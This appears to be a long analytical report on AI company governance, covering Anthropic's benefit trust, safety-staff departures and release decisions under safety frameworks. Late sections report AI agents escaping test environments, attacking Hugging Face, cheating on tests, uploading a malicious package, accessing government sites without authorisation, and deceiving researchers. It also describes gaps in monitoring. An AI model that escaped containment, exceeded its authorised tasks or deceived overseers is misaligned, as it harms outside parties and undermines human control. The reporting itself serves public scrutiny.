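Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Unless the Responsible Scaling Policy's exception for marginal risk applied, a trust that opposed a release would have to persuade its directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. That might take weeks, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

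### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have worried since 2024 that shareholders could take the trust's power away. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, under terms the company had not published.

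Anthropic had disclosed this possibility itself. Under a provision it called a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to the lawyers' account on the Harvard forum, the company needed a way to correct mistakes because the trust was an experiment. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power over the board.

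It is reasonable to have a failsafe that lets shareholders override the trust, since otherwise nobody could correct it. That does not answer the complaint about secrecy, which matters because a rule requiring 90% of shareholders would leave the trust secure in most disputes, while one requiring 60% might not. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reported shortly before the prospectus came out that the trust could block important decisions under rules that were still undisclosed.

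The certificate requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to act through their directors, which they may not have before an ordinary release.

After reading the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz also judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members' careers support that judgment. They have run charities, a central bank and a think tank, and Stubbs is a physicist, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

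The legal limits on the trust's directors are also somewhat unclear. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* in 2024 that they had the same legal duties to shareholders as other directors, and was confident that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. If he meant that directors could not dismiss a chief executive at great cost to shareholders, he was probably too confident. Delaware law protects the directors of a public benefit corporation if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who considered the shareholders' losses and still put the public first would have a good defence.

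### Why a legal majority was not enough

No court reversed Altman's dismissal, and WilmerHale found it within the board's discretion. But the directors could not make it last without employees who would keep working, a successor the staff would accept, and a partner willing to keep supplying money and computing power. They had secured none of these before they acted, and their one-sentence explanation gave nobody a reason to help them.

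Better preparation might have changed the result. If the directors had first told Altman what they suspected, hired investigators and then published documents showing that he had misreported safety approvals, some employees would still have followed him, but others might have stayed. But these steps might also have prevented the dismissal. Sutskever kept the plan secret because he thought Altman would stop it if he knew.

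Anthropic's share structure would not prevent a similar revolt. It keeps Amazon and Google from voting, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could threaten to leave, and the other founders could use their standing in the company to encourage them.

The SSC's power to halt a release is much smaller than the power OpenAI's board used in 2023 to dismiss Altman, but it is probably easier to use. If the committee delayed the weapons model for a month, employees would keep their jobs and shares, Altman would still be in charge, and few people would resign. The committee would still face strong resistance if a rival was about to launch or if the model was worth billions of dollars to the company.

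OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get their chief executive back. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

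## What happened when safety leaders left

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together, and the company reinstated its chief executive within days. Its safety leaders have since left one or two at a time, with much less effect. How much outsiders can learn from a departure depends on the person's job.

Some people make decisions under a frontier safety framework, as OpenAI's chief executive does. Others run the work those decisions depend on, such as testing models or building filters. The rest of a company's safety staff do research or give advice that its framework doesn't require before a release. If a company were about to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen, replacing the chief executive would change who approved the release, and losing the head of testing would change what the chief executive knew about the model. Losing a researcher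 who studies how to control future systems might not affect either.

### Few of the leavers held a decision

Almost nobody who left had the power to approve or refuse a release. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic. The only announced change among the two companies' final decision-makers came in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic planned the handover and named Kaplan when it announced the change, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer.

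Of the safety leaders who left OpenAI, Sandhini Agarwal came closest to having authority over a safety decision. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported in April 2025 that she chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model but only advises on releases. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term as chair should have ended by then unless OpenAI had renewed it, and the framework doesn't name the group's members, so it's unclear whether she was still chair when she left.

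In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Google's framework leaves the release decision to an unnamed "governance function", so outsiders can't tell whether his departure changed who approves models. They would have the same difficulty at Meta, which does not identify the "leadership team" that approves its models. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* also mentions departures from xAI, but xAI's framework doesn't name its risk owners, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the risk owners left.

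### OpenAI's safety posts since 2024

At OpenAI, the people who left or changed jobs mostly led safety work or did safety research. Obsolete reported many of the changes up to April 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a later round.

| Date | Person and role | Kind of job | Stated reason | Successor | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment | Other safety staff | A personal project | Jakub Pachocki, as chief scientist | None as chief scientist; OpenAI dissolved Superalignment |
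| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | Other safety staff | Safety had lost out to products | John Schulman led alignment until he left in August 2024 | Post ended with the team |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness | Ran the work | No announcement; moved to AI reasoning | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | None apparent |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Other safety staff | Limits on publishing, among others | None; other departments absorbed his team | Post ended |
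| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems | Ran the work | Wanted to try something new | Johannes Heidecke | A few weeks at most |
| March 2025 | Candela, head of preparedness | Ran the work | Wanted to return to hands-on work | None until February 2026 | About ten months |
| December 2025 | Head of preparedness post advertised | Runs the work | – | Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic | Filled about two months later |
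| July 2026 | Heidecke, head of safety systems | Ran the work | None known; he left after a reorganisation | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | None |
| July 2026 | Scandinaro, head of preparedness | Ran the work | Moved to study self-improving AI | Several subject leaders under Jain | Disputed |
| By October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of launch safety reports | Ran the work | The company's culture was "broken" | None announced | Unknown |

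Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was no longer a director when he left. He and Leike ran Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power, but Fortune later reported that it never got that much. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team did not approve releases, so he was complaining about priorities and resources, not about losing authority over a decision.

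Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence. When he left, OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised the company on that question. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

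Heidecke left after OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job now covers both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. An evaluator who found a problem during training might be heard sooner, but to delay the launch, she would have to persuade an executive who was also responsible for research.

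### The head of preparedness

The head of preparedness ran much of the testing that OpenAI's release decisions depended on. All three people who held the post left it for other work inside the company, two of them within about eight months of starting.

OpenAI did not announce Madry's move. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Candela announced his own move on LinkedIn about three weeks after it happened. He wrote that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team because he had drifted too far from technical work.

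The post then stayed empty until February 2026. OpenAI had advertised it in December at $550,000 a year plus shares. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the new head would develop threat models, run evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision about safeguards, so the new head would presumably have prepared the case for it.

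OpenAI therefore had no head of preparedness for about ten of the 31 months between the framework's publication and the end of July 2026. Testing may have continued without one. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams were sharing the work and that the SAG had taken over governance. But an evaluator who thought the filters had faced only easy tests would have had no single manager whose main job was to hear that objection. Another former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

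### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, soon after disclosing that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply on 18 August.

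"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said. The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when *The Next Web* published this reply.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro had moved to a narrower role studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI's reply answers the charge that nobody owned the work, because it named Jain as the executive responsible for all of it. But Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems, while Scandinaro had been responsible only for preparedness.

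Dividing the work by subject could leave gaps. Someone might use a model both to learn how to grow a pathogen and to break into a laboratory's computers. The biology and cyber leaders could each find the model's help in their own subject tolerable, and Jain would have to notice that the combination was worse. But, as The Next Web pointed out, companies can end up filing warnings with a central team and not acting on them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may see problems earlier.

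The Next Web also wrote that the old team had "owned" the decision about whether a model was too dangerous. That overstates the team's power, since the framework had always left the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. Breaking up the team could have weakened the evidence for that decision, but it did not remove anyone's veto. In early August, after the reported change, OpenAI still restricted work on Astra.

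### Robinson's criticism

Before leaving OpenAI, David Robinson spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (reported in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

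He objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and wanted safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

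The approach works tolerably well when a chatbot gives bad advice that the company can correct the next day, but badly for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first failure could be an outbreak. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so with Astra in August, which partly supports its reply but doesn't show whether it is careful enough with its other models.

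Robinson criticized how fast the company moved from one launch to the next. He did not complain that nobody knew who made the decisions. Naming the chief executive as the decision-maker would not address his criticism if the chief executive was the one setting the pace.

### Three departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published *Scoop* (2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and had no stated role under its Responsible Scaling Policy. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

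His resignation is therefore poor evidence that Kaplan or Amodei had made a bad decision, and better evidence that some staff did not trust any company, including one with named decision-makers, to keep making good decisions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but did not resign.

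Mrinank Sharma's job was closer to release decisions because he led research on safeguards. He left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not describe a decision he disagreed with. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to study poetry.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which reviews the company's Risk Reports. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. At METR he could use what he had learned inside the company without relying on newspapers to print it. But Anthropic's policy bars people with a financial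 interest from conducting formal external reviews, so he could not take part in one if he kept any Anthropic shares.

### What leavers were free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2019, but few outsiders knew of them.

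Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, risking shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He described the terms to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in Vox the day after Leike left. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless the agreement bound both sides.

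This makes the silence of earlier leavers hard to interpret. Someone who left in 2022 and said nothing may have been satisfied, or may have been protecting money they stood to lose. A polite farewell is also weak evidence under such terms. Statements made after May 2024 are more informative, although people may still hold shares or want to work in the industry again. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he still held shares in OpenAI, its main competitor.

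Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the person may still raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The promise is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the board could approve removing it. The other frameworks described earlier do not seem to contain an equivalent promise.

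Confidentiality separately limits disclosure of the most useful evidence. A former evaluator may be free to write that the company was careless, but not to publish the test that shows it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

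The three fired researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and another advisory council, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

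Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks the details of a weapons test. But staff who don't know what they're allowed to share may stop talking to outside evaluators, and those conversations are one of the few ways information reaches anyone the chief executive doesn't control. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion, and its independent members would be more believable than either side.

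### Bengio's call to leave

On the day of the open letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies in an essay addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had once played down the dangers because he loved the research and assumed that others would find a solution in time. The listeners in Darley and Latané's experiment may have relied on others in a similar way.

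The large developers do not seem to have answered him directly. They could reply that the people who stay may be the ones raising objections. If the evaluator who doubts the filter tests resigns, the chief executive may replace her with someone who doesn't doubt them, and the model may be released on schedule. Hubinger's example also shows that a senior employee can sometimes warn the public without resigning.

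Bengio's advice is more persuasive for people whose presence mainly helps a company recruit, or whose objections it has already ignored, than for someone who can still change what the chief executive sees. People who leave might have more effect if they went together, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. A company might find it hard to release a model if its whole testing team was about to leave.

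### Power, publicity or ordinary turnover

The safety leaders may have left because their jobs lacked power. Leike's complaint supports this explanation, as does how easily OpenAI left the preparedness post empty. But the framework never gave these people the power to stop a release, so their departures can't show that the company took it away. The departures do show that the jobs offered little protection, and a head of preparedness whom the company can reassign without explanation has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

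Former employees can also hold a company to account in public. Kokotajlo is the best example: he disclosed a specific practice, and OpenAI had to explain it and changed the terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did something similar on a smaller scale in April 2025. He was broadly pleased with the new version of the Preparedness Framework but pointed out a change that an outsider might have missed. OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test models after extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Broader warnings like Coxon's attract far more attention but don't give the company a particular decision to defend.

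Former employees cannot make the company account for its decisions, though, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Like Gebru and Mitchell after they lost their jobs at Google, they have to criticise the next release without seeing the evidence for it.

Ordinary turnover may explain many of the remaining departures. The Next Web cited a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including the heads of revenue and applications. Fidji Simo, who ran applications, left for health reasons. One source told Axios that the wider changes were an overdue removal of weak leaders. Some researchers had other complaints. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI because of advertising in ChatGPT.

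Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is the closest figure to a departure rate, but he had left the company months before and was not working from its personnel records. Staff also tend to follow a leader they like, so several resignations after Leike's may reflect one dispute rather than many independent judgments about safety.

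To tell whether safety staff leave unusually often, researchers would need to know how many people held each kind of job at the start of a year, how many left or changed roles, and how many the company hired. They would need the same figures for other staff of similar seniority and length of service. Kokotajlo's figures would suggest that safety staff left at about twice the usual rate if a quarter of OpenAI's comparable researchers left over the same period, but at about the usual rate if nearly half did.

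The figures would also have to list resignations, dismissals and internal moves separately, or they would not show what happened to the preparedness post, whose holders all stayed at OpenAI. Confidential exit interviews by someone outside the company would help explain why people left their posts. Developers already have most of the numbers in their personnel records. A regulator could require them to report how long each safety post stayed empty, which would not help a competitor build a model.

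## What the named decision-makers decided

A company's decisions are more direct evidence of whether naming a decision-maker makes a difference than departing safety leaders' descriptions of its culture. The table lists ten decisions from 2024 to 2026, including launches, delays and changes to the rules themselves.

| Decision | Who should have made it | Person publicly identified as deciding | Did the company follow its framework? | Who explained the decision |
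|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o (May 2024) | Chief executive or a delegate | None apparent | OpenAI said so; some staff disagreed | A spokeswoman |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | None apparent | Not disclosed at launch | A product executive |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard (May 2025) | Board | None apparent | Apparently | Unsigned log entry |
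| Anthropic applies stronger safeguards (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | None apparent | Apparently | Jared Kaplan, the RSO |
| xAI releases Grok 4 (July 2025) | Not specified | None apparent | It had only a draft | A safety adviser |
| Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Board | None apparent | Apparently | Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky |
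| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Chief executive and RSO | None apparent | No rule required the decision | Company announcements |
| OpenAI halts some training (August 2026) | Chief executive or a delegate | None apparent | Yes, and it went further | Mia Glaese, and unsigned posts |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Chief executive or a delegate | None apparent | Not disclosed | Saachi Jain |
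| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | Chief executive and RSO | Dario Amodei announced it | No rule required the decision | Amodei |

In most of these cases, the person who explained the decision did not hold the office that should have made it. A spokeswoman or head of safety can explain a launch without having to defend it if it goes wrong.

### Three launches under pressure

GPT-4o was one of the first models to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. One person told the paper that "we basically failed at the process". An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

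Both accounts could be true, because the framework set no minimum time for testing. Staff could have finished every test but left no one time to question the scores. If the evaluator in the running example had objected that the filters were given only easy tests, she would have been asking the chief executive to cancel a launch that already had a party planned. OpenAI has not disclosed who fixed the date, or whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) asked for more time.

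Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. A product executive said Google considered the release experimental. Google published a short card about three weeks later, but critics complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises of openness it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those promises.

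Google may well have finished its tests before the launch, but nobody outside the company could check. Its framework at the time gave the decision to an unnamed "governance body", so the parliamentarians had to address their complaint to the company as a whole. Labelling a model "experimental" also does little to reduce its danger if anyone can use it.

xAI had no final framework to break when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It had published a draft in February and missed its own deadline for finishing it in May. Grok 4 came out a day after an earlier version had praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, and xAI published no safety report with the new model. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results at the time. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called its conduct irresponsible and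 reckless.

xAI apologised for the Hitler posts and blamed a software change. Two months earlier, when Grok had kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, the company had blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone it did not name. It identified a faulty change each time, but not the manager who should have caught it. The company faced more demanding questions in January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. None of xAI's risk owners had responsibility for that kind of harm, so outside bodies had to do the questioning.

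### Anthropic's shortfalls and its stronger safeguards

In a 2024 review, Anthropic reported some of its own failures, including late evaluations, altered test tasks and weak methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Its policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power became dangerous. Anthropic also reported that in one subject it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, because its methods could not predict so far ahead with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead.

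In three of the four cases, Anthropic's remedy was to change or clarify the rule. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Some of the changes were sensible, since a test rushed to meet a deadline may be worse than one that is three days late. But Anthropic itself decided which of the requirements it had missed were unreasonable. It also appointed a new RSO when it published the findings, but presented the handover as planned, not as a consequence of them.

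Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, just before it had to meet it. The standard is a set of protections against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

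The board had to approve the change, which Anthropic described as a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that it might exclude any employee with access to the systems that handle the weights, which would be a large gap. He also objected that it came so soon before Anthropic needed to comply. The company may have recognised that no developer could yet stop a skilled insider. If so, it could have explained this when it made the change, and the directors could have asked why nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

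Anthropic's decision to apply the stronger safeguards was its clearest success under the policy. Its tests had not shown that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, but the company could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters for dangerous biological questions as well as the security measures. Kaplan, one of the two people responsible for the decision, explained the danger to *Time* magazine himself.

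Here a written threshold led to a specific action, and one of the named decision-makers defended it in public. But the safeguards allowed Anthropic to release the model, so the case doesn't show that Kaplan or Amodei would have refused a launch.

### Withdrawing the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 of the policy.

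The old commitment already had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers had understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

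Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. If it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The old rules had also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

An entry in Anthropic's public log shows how the second problem could arise. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. If it had, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report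 on sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one.

The board had to approve the rewrite too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, defended it in a long post, and Kaplan told *Time* that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone. These explanations were better than those outsiders received for the 2025 change, but they came from people who had proposed or drafted the new rules. The directors who approved the rules did not publish their reasons.

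Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first. They feared that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report disclosing a high risk would attract less attention than a pause. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to prefer the new version to retaining a promise that the company would not honour, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and started publishing Risk Reports.

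Their argument is reasonable if Anthropic would not have paused. But the two executives who decide on releases had proposed removing the rule most likely to force them to refuse one. If a future model could help someone make a pathogen and the filters were too weak, the executives could release it without breaking a commitment to stop, and would have to explain only why they thought the benefits justified the risk.

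### Withholding Mythos

In April 2026, two months after withdrawing the commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was not required to hold the model back, but it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. It appears to have kept models of this class from the general public until June.

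Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had dropped its references to cyber operations, so the policy no longer covered the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic had also just updated the policy to state more clearly that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if no rule required it.

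Amodei and the RSO could therefore be more cautious than the written rules required. But they could also have released Mythos without breaking those rules, and an overseer would have had no specific commitment to hold them to.

### When models acted on outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the agent had coordinated with other agents to try to cheat on its tests, and that OpenAI did not know about the escape while it was happening. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three such escapes in three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for the tests.

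Anthropic and Meta then found similar breaches of their own. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers download Python code. In September OpenAI disclosed more cases, including agents accessing government websites without authorisation.

The public explanation for the Hugging Face attack came mainly from OpenAI as a company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists "OpenAI" as its author. It acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. It does not identify who decided that partial monitoring was enough or who approved tests with lowered safeguards.

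Most of the consequences fell on OpenAI's research. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. No executive appears to have lost pay or a job because of the attack, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have been fined.

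The frameworks gave the companies little reason to punish anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic promise corrective action if they confirm a violation of their rules. But an agent can break out of a test even if staff followed every rule, and someone may still have been careless in approving the test. The British regulators would ask whether the responsible manager had taken reasonable steps, but neither company's framework requires anyone to ask that after an incident.

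OpenAI's new monitoring also leaves some responsibility unclear. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, but it did not specify which team must act if the others hesitate. Like the listeners in Darley and Latané's experiment, the three teams might wait for one another, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

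### OpenAI's training halt

About two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

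In its August post, OpenAI disclosed that it had also gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It wrote that it needed an approach that extended "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework.

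Mia Glaese, who led OpenAI's safety work, told Sources News that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after the post. It released Astra widely in September, but Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that it restricted the model's strongest cyber tools to a limited group of testers.

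The framework probably influenced this decision. It had defined the Critical threshold before Astra existed, and OpenAI applied the rule without waiting for proof that the model had crossed it. In the weapons example, the equivalent would be adding safeguards because the evaluators could not rule out the danger. But the framework had not prevented the company from running the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down.

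### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch an improved version of Astra in October but said on 28 September that it would not go ahead. In internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

News organisations disagreed about whether the decision was final. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, and Gangwar called it a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said more neutrally that the company had chosen not to release the model.

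Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. AP reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, so staff objections evidently reached someone who could act on them.

It is unclear who made the decision. Jain may have made it, if Altman had delegated it to her, or she may have been explaining his decision. The SAG's advice is also unknown. The public explanation might have looked much the same if Jain had mistakenly held back a model that was safe enough, or if she had recommended release and Altman had refused.

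The "bar" is also hard to find in the Preparedness Framework. None of its thresholds covers deceiving staff or exceeding instructions. Those behaviours would matter when OpenAI judged the safeguards on a model that had crossed a threshold. They would also put off customers, who do not want an assistant that opens applications without permission, so OpenAI could have held back the model for commercial reasons as well as safety ones.

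### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in an essay on his website that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wrote that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Gangwar reports that pretraining moved from November to January.

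Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which keeps finished models from customers. The six-week delay applied to pretraining, so it postponed a model that didn't exist yet. Lotz also lists paused launches among the voluntary measures in the essay, so Anthropic may have done both at different times.

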